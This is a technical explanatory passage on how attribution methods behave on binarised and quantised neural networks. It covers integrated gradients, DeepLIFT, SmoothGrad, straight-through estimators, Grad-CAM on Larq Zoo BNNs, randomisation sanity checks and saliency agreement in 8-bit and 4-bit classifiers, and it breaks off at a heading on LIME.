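Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output rises by 2.

| Method | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, identity STE | (1, 1) | 2 |
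| Integrated gradients, clipped STE | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 |
| GIG | (0, 2) | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | (1, 1) | 2 |

All the boundaries here are perpendicular to an axis, so GIG's uniqueness proof applies. GIG gives x₂ all the credit because x₂ crosses its threshold last. If the threshold for x₂ were 0.2, x₁ would get all the credit. DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints, so it ignores the order and divides the credit equally.

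Equal credit depends on how the network is built, although it looks more sensible when both features are required. Adding a second copy of h₂ and changing the output to sign(h₁ + h₂ + h₂ − 2.5) leaves the network's output the same for every input, but DeepLIFT now gives (2/3, 4/3). Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT for this reason. GIG still gives (0, 2), since it depends only on the function the network computes. The identity form has a similar weakness, because writing h₁ as sign(3x₁ − 0.9) leaves the neuron's output unchanged but changes the identity attributions to (3, 1).

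For ordinary networks, the disagreement between methods may not matter much. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients correlated very highly on several image and text tasks, except in a network that multiplies activations, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer, and predicts that the two will be similar when there are few layers. Neither result necessarily applies to deep BNNs. Ancona and colleagues used ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations, whose average slopes vary far less than those of a sign step.

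A stricter test than completeness also fails to settle which attribution is best. Ancona and colleagues propose Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to sum to the change in output when those features are removed. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. In the two-neuron network, removing either feature alone lowers the output by 2, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of (2, 2). Removing both also lowers it by 2, so completeness requires a total of 2, not 4. No pair of scores can meet both requirements. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly. They therefore measure how closely the scores track the effects of removing random groups of features, which can be done for a BNN with forward passes alone.

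## SmoothGrad and sensitivity to noise

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a continuous network, this average normally equals the gradient of the network's average output under the same noise, so the saliency map shows how the average score near the image responds to each pixel. Sign and rounding steps break this equality because they make the output jump. The average output still changes smoothly with the input, but the averaged gradients leave out the effect of the jumps.

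### Two averages

Take a single sign unit with input z = 0.5 and add Gaussian noise n with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The slope of sign(z + n) is zero unless z + n is exactly 0, so the average true gradient is 0. The average output, however, is

E[sign(z + n)] = 2Φ(z/σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Raising z makes an output of −1 less likely, so the average rises. Its derivative is (2/σ) × φ(z/σ), where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. At z = 0.5 this is 4 × 0.242, or about 0.97.

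In practice, the software averages surrogate gradients. The clipped straight-through estimator has a slope of 1 whenever z + n lies between −1 and 1. That happens with probability 0.84, so the average surrogate is 0.84. This is fairly close to 0.97, but only by luck, as the same calculation for other inputs shows:

| z | Average true gradient | Gradient of the average output | Average clipped surrogate |
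|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The surrogate is about nine times too large at z = 1.5 and too small at z = 0. If a score sums many such units, the SmoothGrad map overstates the attribution of pixels that feed units far from their thresholds.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analyse the same problem in robot simulators, where contact between objects causes jumps. They point out that the averaged gradient of a step function has no variance, because every sampled gradient is zero. A SmoothGrad map can therefore stay the same with fresh noise and still be wrong.

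Replacing the step with a steep continuous curve restores the equality in theory, but Suh and colleagues warn that an estimate from a finite sample can look stable and still be badly wrong. With tanh(100r) in place of the sign function and z = 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies account for nearly all of the gradient. An average over 50 copies, the number usually recommended for SmoothGrad, has a 38% chance of including none of them.

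Some published equivalences for SmoothGrad do not hold for functions that jump. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) states that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same expected explanation for any function. *GLIME* (2023) equates SmoothGrad with an average of the noise multiplied by the output. For the sign unit at z = 0.5, that average is 0.97, while SmoothGrad with the true gradient gives 0.

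### The noise behind the straight-through estimator

Noise also gives the straight-through estimator its best theoretical justification. Suppose the noise u is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. For z in the same range, z + u is positive with probability (1 + z)/2, so

E[sign(z + u)] = 2 × (1 + z)/2 − 1 = z

Outside that range the noise cannot change the sign, so the average stays at −1 or 1. The average output is therefore hard tanh, and its derivative equals the clipped slope. Spallanzani, Cavigelli and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Additive Noise Annealing and Approximation Properties of Quantized Neural Networks* and interpret the estimator as using no noise in the forward pass and uniform noise in the backward pass.

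*Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov and Yanush, 2020) shows that the correct slope is always twice the probability density of the noise, so different noise distributions give different estimators. Logistic noise, which has a bell-shaped density with heavier tails than the normal one, gives the tanh form. No noise distribution gives the identity form, because the area under a density must be 1 and the area under a constant slope of 1 is infinite.

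This interpretation explains why halving the sign neuron's weights and bias makes its clipped gradient at (1, 1) non-zero. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 cannot flip the sign of a weighted sum of 1.5, but it flips the sign of 0.75 in 12.5% of cases. Shekhovtsov and Yanush note that their estimator stays the same if the noise is rescaled along with the neuron, whereas hand-designed slopes do not adapt to the rescaling.

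The identity form also has a sound basis for a quantiser with many levels. Uniform noise exactly one grid step wide makes the average rounded value equal to the original value, so the slope of that average is exactly 1 as long as nothing clips. With Gaussian noise, the slope stays within 1.5% of 1 if the standard deviation is at least half a step, which on a grid from −1 to 1 is about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.067 at 4 bits. SmoothGrad with the identity form is therefore almost exactly right for a single 8-bit rounding step at any ordinary noise level.

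### Why the justification weakens with depth

The noise argument is exact for one sign unit whose output feeds a linear function. With a second sign unit after it, the estimator needs an approximation. Consider

h = sign(z + u), output = sign(h + 0.5 + v)

where u and v are independent uniform noise between −1 and 1. If h is 1, the second unit always outputs 1. If h is −1, its input before noise is −0.5 and its average output is −0.5. Changing h by 2 thus changes the average output by 1.5, and the exact gradient with respect to z is 0.75. The estimator instead uses the second unit's slope at whichever value h happens to have, which is 0 for h = 1 and 1 for h = −1. At z = 0.4, the possible answers are:

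| Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the average output | 0.75 |
| Clipped estimator, averaged over noisy forward passes | 0.30 |
| Clipped estimator, forward pass without noise | 0 |
| Hard tanh in place of both sign steps | 1 |

The last row differs from the first because averaging each layer separately is not the same as averaging the whole network. The outputs also differ, with the noisy network averaging 0.55 and the hard tanh network giving 0.9.

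Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, derive the estimator for deep networks and show that it needs such a linear approximation at every later layer. The approximation improves when each layer has many units, because flipping one unit then changes the next layer's sums only slightly. They tested a network with three hidden layers of five units each, small enough to calculate the exact gradient. Using the hard tanh slope when the noise was logistic made the estimated gradient far less accurate.

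Shekhovtsov and Yanush found the same dependence on width when they trained a network to compress newsgroup posts into 8, 64 or 256 bits. With few bits, the straight-through estimators consistently pointed in wrong directions, and the errors shrank as the number of bits grew. Using the identity form added bias, and so did removing the noise from the forward pass. A BNN on a device runs without that noise, so its saliency maps also have the bias caused by removing it.

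These measurements concern gradients for the weights. The derivation also applies to pixels, since a pixel also affects the output through the first layer's sums, but the errors might differ in size. Adding noise also changes the classifier slightly. On CIFAR-10, Shekhovtsov and Yanush trained a network with logistic noise that scored 89.6% with the noise switched off and 90.6% when they averaged ten noisy passes.

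Reducing the noise brings the smoothed network closer to the real one. Additive noise annealing therefore starts training with noise on the weights and biases and reduces it until only the quantised network remains. When Spallanzani and colleagues reduced the noise in both the forward and backward passes, gradients stopped reaching the earlier layers once the noise was gone. Keeping some noise in the backward pass worked better, but it meant differentiating a different network from the one used in the forward pass.

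Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini (2022) prove in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* that the outputs of a network smoothed layer by layer converge to those of the quantised network if the smoothing shrinks suitably faster in layers nearer the input. They stress that the theorem covers only the forward pass, so it doesn't show that the gradients are right. In their experiments, the shape of the noise had at most a minor effect on accuracy, but the order in which the layers lost their noise was essential.

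### How quantised layers amplify perturbations

SmoothGrad adds noise to the pixels, and later layers can amplify it. Rounding either removes a small difference between two activations or enlarges it to a full step, which is 0.86 on a 3-bit grid from 0 to 6.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured the effect of rounding on adversarial images. They ran 128 CIFAR-10 images and their altered versions through a Wide ResNet. After the first convolutional layer, they divided the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations by the length of the original activations. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this relative distance when the pixel changes were small, but increased it when they exceeded 3 of the 255 brightness levels. In VGG-16, the distance grew from layer to layer, and more so with fewer bits. A change small enough for rounding to remove at first can therefore grow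 through the layers until rounding magnifies it.

The consequences are visible in the Wide ResNet's accuracy under an attack that takes a single gradient step and changes each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Activations | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5-bit | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4-bit | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3-bit | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2-bit | 84.9% | 8.5% |
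| 1-bit | 42.0% | 9.0% |

At 5 bits, the network is as accurate as the original on clean images but clearly easier to fool, so measuring accuracy on clean images won't detect the amplification.

Random noise could have a similar effect on SmoothGrad. For example, if a first-layer filter has 27 weights of ±1, covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, noise of 20% of the pixel range gives its sum a standard deviation of about 1.04. A neuron whose sum is 0.5 above the threshold then flips in 32% of the noisy copies, compared with 0.8% at 4% noise. Each flip changes the values that later layers receive, so at 20% noise SmoothGrad averages gradients from many activation patterns that the original image does not produce. Widdicombe and Julier suggest that amplification is why BNNs gave their clearest SmoothGrad maps at only 2–6% noise.

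The measurements of Lin and colleagues support this only indirectly, because attacks use changes chosen to do damage, while random changes largely cancel. Their full-precision network kept 91% accuracy under random changes of up to 8 levels, compared with 39% under attack. They did not report a random-noise test for ordinary quantised networks, but they tested a network with 1-bit activations, trained with a penalty to stop its layers from amplifying differences. It kept 94% accuracy under the same random noise, so low precision does not by itself make a network fragile.

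Reducing the noise doesn't make the surrogate more accurate, though it may make a BNN's map look cleaner. For the sign unit at z = 0.5, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average clipped surrogate from 0.84 to 1.00, while the gradient of the average output falls from 0.97 to 0.00003. As the noise shrinks, the SmoothGrad map approaches the plain surrogate map.

### A smoothed gradient without derivatives

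The gradient of the average output can be estimated from outputs alone. Write the average as an integral over noisy images y, weighting each score S(y) by the Gaussian density p(y − x). Moving the original image x shifts the density but doesn't change the score at any fixed y, so the derivative acts only on p. The derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to its centre is the density times (y − x)/σ², which gives

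∂E[S(x + n)]/∂xᵢ = E[nᵢ × S(x + n)] / σ²

The procedure adds noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, multiplies each score by the noise that each pixel received, averages the results and divides by the variance of the noise. Suh and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even when the function is discontinuous. They also subtract the score of the noise-free image from every noisy score, which reduces the estimate's random error without changing its expected value.

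For the sign neuron at (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, the smoothed gradient is (0.58, 0.29), which matches the 2:1 ratio of the weights. Computing it requires neither a surrogate nor access to the network's interior, but the noise must be large enough to flip the neuron's output. With σ = 0.1, the output flips in about one of every 100 billion noisy copies of the input, so any realistic sample gives zero for both features.

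The main drawback for images is the number of noisy copies needed. All the pixels change at once, so each pixel's estimate picks up random error from all the others. Suppose the score responds almost linearly to the noise, with gradient g. A single noisy copy then estimates gᵢ, the gradient at pixel i, with a variance of ‖g‖² + gᵢ². For an image with d values, averaging N copies leaves a total error about √((d + 1)/N) times as long as the gradient, and the cosine similarity between the estimated and correct maps is about 1/√(1 + d/N).

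| Colour image | Values | Similarity after 50 passes | Passes for a similarity of 0.9 | Passes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.13 | 13,000 | 307,000 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.02 | 640,000 | 15 million |

A device that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about 11 minutes to reach a similarity of 0.9 for the larger image, and over four hours to reduce the error to 10%. These times are best cases, because jumps in the score add variation that a linear response doesn't have.

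Using the surrogate gradient s as a first guess could reduce the cost, though this still needs testing on BNNs. The estimate becomes

s + average of n × (S(x + n) − S(x) − s · n) / σ²

The noisy passes now estimate only the correction to s, and the result is unbiased even if s is a poor guess. If the surrogate predicts half of the variance in the score, about half as many passes are needed for the same accuracy.

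Estimating fewer values saves more passes. If a 224 × 224 image is divided into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and every pixel in a block receives the same noise, there are only 196 values to estimate. Reaching a similarity of 0.9 then takes about 840 passes. The map shows how the score responds to the brightness of whole blocks, so it cannot distinguish edges or textures within a block.

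## Saliency maps of binarised and full-precision networks compared

In a short 2021 workshop paper, Widdicombe and Julier compared saliency maps from BNNs and full-precision networks on ImageNet photographs, judging the maps by eye. Plain gradient maps looked much the same for both, SmoothGrad maps were noisier for the BNNs, and Grad-CAM gave consistently sensible maps for only one BNN. These results are early evidence, and the straight-through estimator (STE) could have directly caused the Grad-CAM failures in only one of the five BNNs.

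### What the comparison found

All ten networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The full-precision ones were VGG16, ResNet50 and three designs for small devices: MobileNet, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The BNNs were BinaryAlexNet, BinaryResNetE18, MeliusNet22, RealToBinaryNet and QuickNet, all from Larq Zoo, an open-source collection of BNNs.

Widdicombe and Julier found it difficult to tell binarised and full-precision networks apart by their plain-gradient saliency maps. They took this as evidence that substitute gradients do not affect the visual quality of the maps.

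They first ran SmoothGrad with 20% noise, the top of the usual 10–20% range. Some of the BNN maps were noisier than the plain gradient maps that SmoothGrad is meant to clean up. They then varied the noise from 1% to 50%. At 50%, the BNN maps were almost random and covered most of the image, while the full-precision maps still showed a vague outline of the object. The BNN maps were clearest at about 2–6% noise, perhaps because quantised layers amplify noise.

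Grad-CAM maps highlighted the object for most of the full-precision networks. Among the BNNs, only QuickNet's maps did so consistently. The other BNNs' maps often highlighted odd patches, mostly background, and one was blank. One full-precision network, EfficientNetB0, had a map that looked reversed for a photograph of a robin.

Widdicombe and Julier offered two possible explanations for the Grad-CAM results. BNNs might store information about location and class differently from full-precision networks, or the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM might be removing informative values. When they left out the ReLU and inverted the maps, some of the BNNs gave results closer to the full-precision ones.

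### Where the straight-through estimator enters Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's gradient is exact if no sign step lies between the chosen convolution and the class score. Larq's documentation page for *BinaryAlexNet* and related models lists the layers of three of the BNNs in order. *MeliusNet* (Bethge, Bartz and colleagues, 2020) and *Larq Compute Engine* (Bannink, Bakthiari and colleagues, 2021) describe the other two.

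| Network | ImageNet accuracy | What follows the last convolution | STE in the Grad-CAM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryAlexNet | 36.3% | Pooling, normalisation, three binarised dense layers | Yes |
| BinaryResNetE18 | 58.3% | Normalisation, shortcut, activation, pooling, full-precision classifier | No |
| MeliusNet22 | 63.6% | Addition to part of the feature map, full-precision classifier | No |
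| QuickNet | 63.3% | Normalisation, shortcut, pooling, full-precision classifier | No |
| RealToBinaryNet | 65.0% | Scaling, activation, shortcut, pooling, full-precision classifier | No |

In BinaryAlexNet, the gradient passes back through three sign steps to reach the last convolution. With the true gradient, every Grad-CAM map would be blank. The maps therefore depend entirely on the STE, and its clipped form could also make them blank if enough values lay outside the cutoff. VGG16 also ends in three dense layers, but they are full-precision, so the STE is a plausible reason for poor maps from BinaryAlexNet.

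For the other four, the estimator cannot have distorted the weights. Suppose only normalisation, a shortcut, pooling and a linear classifier follow the convolution. Normalisation multiplies feature map Aᵏ by a constant aₖ and adds another constant, the shortcut adds a separate signal, pooling averages over the Z cells, and the classifier multiplies by cₖ. Every cell then has the same gradient, so the Grad-CAM weight is

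wₖ = cₖaₖ / Z

The sum Σₖ wₖAᵏ is what each cell of the last convolution adds to the class score, apart from a constant. An activation function makes the gradient vary from cell to cell, but it is still the network's own gradient. If these maps are misleading, the cause must be how Grad-CAM uses the gradient or the network itself.

### What the last convolution leaves out

A plausible cause is the point at which Grad-CAM reads the feature maps. Widdicombe and Julier used the toolkit tf-keras-vis. Its current version, shown in *Source code for tf_keras_vis.utils.model_modifiers*, uses the output of the last convolutional layer itself, before any separate normalisation or activation. The Keras example by fchollet (2020), *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, instead reads the maps after an activation. Widdicombe and Julier do not report which layer or version they used, so the following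 explanation is a hypothesis.

The raw output of a convolution can be negative everywhere. Suppose one feature map has a weight of 0.5, and its values are −3 on the background and −1 on the object. The products are −1.5 and −0.5. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets both to zero, so the saliency map is blank.

The network normalises these values before passing them on. If the channel's mean is −2.5 and its standard deviation is 1, the values become −0.5 on the background and 1.5 on the object. The weight is still 0.5, so the products are −0.25 and 0.75, and the ReLU now keeps the object and removes the background. Reading the feature map one layer later therefore gives a sensible map instead of a blank one, with the same network and gradient.

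This example fits only half of what Widdicombe and Julier found. Leaving out the ReLU would be enough to make the object appear brighter than the background, since −0.5 is higher than −1.5. Also inverting the map would highlight the background instead.

A shortcut could explain why inversion helped. It carries a signal around the last convolution, so a map read at the convolution does not include it. In this made-up case, the last convolution partly cancels a strong signal from the shortcut:

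| Contribution to the class score | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Grad-CAM at the convolution gives a blank map. Removing the ReLU and inverting the map gives 1.5 on the object and 0.5 on the background. The inverted map highlights where the last convolution lowers the score most, even though it looks right. A map taken after the addition would show the object without inversion.

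Skipping an activation can have a similar effect. Suppose a channel counts against the class, with a weight of −0.5, and has a value of −3 on the background. If a ReLU follows, it turns −3 into 0, so the background contributes nothing through that channel. Grad-CAM at the convolution instead multiplies −3 by −0.5 and adds 1.5 to the background's score. Users of the toolkit have met this problem in a full-precision MobileNetV3. The GitHub pull request *Fix penultimate layer search condition* reports that the network's maps were occasionally inverted because the convolution's output did not include important activations. EfficientNetB0's reversed map for the robin may have the same cause.

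A further complication is that MeliusNet22's last convolution produces only 64 channels, which the network adds to part of a larger feature map. The block counts that Bethge and colleagues give imply that this feature map has 512 channels. A saliency map taken at that convolution therefore covers only an eighth of the channels that reach the classifier, and it omits the values those channels held before the addition.

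QuickNet's success fits the hypothesis. According to Bannink and colleagues, its binarised layers apply a ReLU before normalisation. Bitorch, a PyTorch library with its own version of QuickNet, uses the same order. In Larq's version the ReLU appears to be part of the convolutional layer, in which case the toolkit would read values that are never negative. The layer lists for the other networks suggest that their outputs can be negative. Accuracy does not explain the difference well, because RealToBinaryNet is slightly more accurate than QuickNet but did not give consistently sensible maps.

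There is also evidence against this hypothesis. In the standard Keras versions of ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, normalisation is a separate layer after the last convolution, so the toolkit's default would read signed values there as well, yet most of the full-precision maps looked sensible. QuickNet also has a shortcut around its last convolution, so leaving out the shortcut does not always spoil a map. For the hypothesis to hold, the raw outputs would have to lie further below zero, relative to their spread, in the BNNs than in the full-precision networks, or the shortcuts would have to contribute more to the prediction. A histogram of the last convolution's outputs would test the first possibility.

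Reading the maps from a different layer would be a more direct test. In tf-keras-vis, this requires naming the layer and switching off the automatic search for a convolution. *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam* shows that if the search is left on and the named layer is not a convolution, the software searches for one, starting from that layer. If the four BNN maps highlight the object at the new layer, the problem was where the maps were read. If they still highlight the background, it becomes more likely that BNNs store information differently. Even then, a bright cell in the background would not prove that the network relies on the background, because each cell in the last layer of a deep network can draw on much of the image.

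A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam - Zero output* recommends checking the activations and gradients separately when a map is blank. Negative activations with positive Grad-CAM weights suggest that the activations were read at the wrong point in the network. Positive activations with negative weights mean that the features at that layer count against the class, and the reply suggests saturation as a possible cause. If all the weights are zero, the gradient did not reach the layer.

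### What the comparison cannot separate

None of the five BNNs was compared with a full-precision network of the same architecture. The closest pair, BinaryResNetE18 and ResNet50, differ in depth and block design as well as precision, so any of these could explain a difference between their maps. Similar maps would also be hard to interpret, because the effects of two differences could cancel out. Training the same architecture once in full precision and once with binary layers would give a cleaner comparison, though maps can also vary between training runs.

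The BNNs also differed from one another. BinaryAlexNet misclassifies almost two thirds of ImageNet images, and a map that looks wrong may correctly show why a network gave a wrong answer. Widdicombe and Julier help readers account for this by marking which images each network classified correctly. The gradient estimators may have differed too, since Bethge and colleagues let the gradient through a sign step whenever its input is within 1.3 of zero, while the usual cutoff is 1.

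Widdicombe and Julier did not calculate an agreement score or run a deletion or insertion test, so the size of the differences is unknown. They judged the best noise level for SmoothGrad by how clear the maps looked, and the clearest maps may not be the most faithful.

They knew that some saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the network's weights, and chose three that had passed a published test for this. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran that test on full-precision networks, using the network's true gradient. Passing it does not show that a method would also pass on a BNN, whose plain gradient map depends on a substitute gradient.

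### Why similar-looking maps are weak evidence

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines in a photograph. An edge detector is not trained and does not use the classifier, but its output looked very similar to some of the maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

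The same thing could make the gradient maps of a BNN and a full-precision network look alike. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and slide two untrained filters along it, one with weights (1, −1) and the other with weights (−1, 1). Subtract 0.5 from each sum, apply an activation function and add up all the results to get a score. With ReLU, the gradient map is

(0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0)

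With the sign function and the clipped estimator, the map is identical. In the flat areas, each filter is in the same state at neighbouring positions, so its positive and negative weights cancel. At the edge, one filter changes state, so the weights no longer cancel. Adebayo and colleagues likewise show that gradient maps of a network with a single convolutional layer mostly capture edges. Two networks can therefore produce identical maps even if neither has learned anything.

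### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues use a parameter-randomisation test to check whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compare each new map with the original. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

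The data-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. This network has memorised the training labels and does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

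Adebayo and colleagues applied the parameter test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks for digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomised, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. It failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised.

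In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. Both methods multiply by the input, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the weights are. But randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, which a viewer can easily miss.

The result therefore depends on how researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, both with their signs and without. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them. For integrated gradients and gradient × input on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while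 the unsigned correlation remained high.

The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image classifier and reports both rank and Pearson correlations. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found more methods that fail it. The paper tested methods that replace the gradient with a relevance score, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations depended little on the later layers.

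Attribution methods that modify the backward pass can produce nearly identical maps for different classes. This matters for BNNs because these methods are an appealing alternative when the gradient is zero. Sixt and colleagues attribute the problem to rules that pass back only positive relevance. Each layer then mixes the scores with non-negative weights, and repeated mixing removes the differences between them. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to its counterpart in the layer below and 40% to the other neuron. After three layers, relevance of (1, 0) becomes (0.504, 0.496), and relevance of (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504). DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive and negative contributions interact.

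### Testing a BNN's maps

The parameter test would be easy to run on the five BNNs and more informative than comparing them with other architectures. A researcher would replace the binary layers' weights with random values of ±1 and leave the full-precision layers as they are. If the plain gradient map hardly changes, most of it came through the shortcuts and is little evidence of what the binary layers learned.

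In this test, the batch normalisation means and variances from training no longer fit once the weights are random, so many values could fall outside the clipped estimator's cutoff. The map would then change greatly, and the method would appear to pass even if the original map had shown only edges. Recomputing the means and variances on a few hundred images before making the new map would reduce this problem.

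*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, but passing it would not show that a BNN's map is right. For the score sign(2x₁) + sign(x₂), the identity estimator's map passes because it changes whenever the weights change. Yet it gives the first feature twice the credit of the second, although both matter equally.

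## Explanations of 8-bit and 4-bit networks

An 8-bit or 4-bit network usually starts as a copy of a trained full-precision one, so comparing the two avoids many of the differences in design and training that complicate comparisons with BNNs. Their attribution maps can still differ a great deal. Among five image classifiers tested in 2026, the average correlation between the maps ranged from 0.99 to 0.11, depending on the architecture and the attribution method. These classifiers had rounded weights but floating-point activations, so their gradients were exact, and gradient errors cannot explain the differences. Researchers have studied neurons and internal features in quantised language models more than which input words mattered.

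### A map can change and still be right

Suppose a network computes

S = 0.24x₁ + 0.26x₂

and an engineer rounds both weights to the nearest 0.5, which leaves S = 0.5x₂. At the input (1, 1), both versions output 0.5. The gradient map is (0.24, 0.26) for the original and (0, 0.5) for the quantised version, so agreement is poor, but each map is faithful to its own network. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the original's output by 0.24 and has no effect on the quantised version. A method that still gave (0.24, 0.26) after quantisation would agree perfectly with the original map and be wrong about the network in use.

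The right measure depends on the purpose. If a hospital has checked a full-precision network's explanations and wants to know whether those checks still apply to the 8-bit version, it needs to measure how closely the two versions' explanations agree. A doctor who wants to know why the 8-bit version flagged a particular scan needs a map that is faithful to that version, whether or not it resembles the full-precision map.

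### Five image classifiers with rounded weights

The most detailed comparison is the July 2026 study by Rabbi and colleagues. They fine-tuned five pretrained image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs and motorbikes from bicycles in 1,000 photographs from Bangladesh. They then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits, choosing values that kept each layer's output close to the original. The table gives the average correlation between the quantised network's map and the original's.

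| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The architecture affected the explanations more than the number of bits did. DenseNet161's explanations at 4 bits stayed far closer to those of the original model than EfficientNet-B0's did at 8 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, the top-20% overlap between LIME maps was 0.143 at 8 bits and 0.128 at 4 bits, barely above the 0.11 expected from two random selections.

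EfficientNet-B0's outputs also changed. On one bicycle photograph, its confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues blame the change on compound scaling, the design rule that increases the network's depth, width and image size together. The rounding scheme may matter too. Nagel and colleagues tested a 4-bit EfficientDet-D1, a detector built on an EfficientNet, and it failed with one step size per layer but not with one per output channel.

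Some individual explanations can change greatly even when the average correlation is close to 1. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits had a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so some images must have had very low ones. A correlation near 0 for about one image in 40, and near 1 for the rest, would produce roughly these figures. The LIME correlations for the same network had a standard deviation of only 0.008, so LIME had no such failures. This suggests that Grad-CAM was unstable on a few images where the network had hardly changed. One possible reason is Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which can remove most of a map and leave only values that depend on small differences.

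### What the deletion and insertion scores show

Rabbi and colleagues also measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves. Subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve gives a single score, which is higher for a more faithful map.

| Network | Grad-CAM, original | 8-bit | 4-bit | LIME, original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
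| VGG19 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

The Grad-CAM scores stayed close to the original scores, and EfficientNet-B0's rose although its maps had changed the most. The new maps resembled the old ones only moderately but were at least as good at finding the pixels that changed the network's confidence, so agreement and faithfulness conflicted in a real network. The LIME scores were less steady, and VGG19's fell from 0.425 to 0.336 at 4 bits.

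The scores can stay stable even when quantisation changes which features a network uses. In the two-weight example above, both maps are perfectly faithful although the quantised network ignores a feature that the original uses. Stable scores are therefore not enough to infer, as Rabbi and colleagues do, that quantisation did not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. Their paper's conclusion also says that quantisation can substantially alter how a network reaches its decisions, which fits the agreement scores better.

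A more direct test would be to delete pixels from the quantised network's input in the order given by the original network's map, then repeat the test with the quantised network's own map. If confidence fell equally fast in both cases, the original map would still be a usable guide to the quantised network. If it fell clearly faster with the quantised network's own map, the important pixels would have changed.

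The scores also need a baseline, such as the score of a random pixel ranking, to show how much of each score comes from the test itself. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, which may already contain enough information to classify the photograph. If the network is 80% confident on the blurred copy, even a poor map can get a large insertion area.

### LIME's own variation

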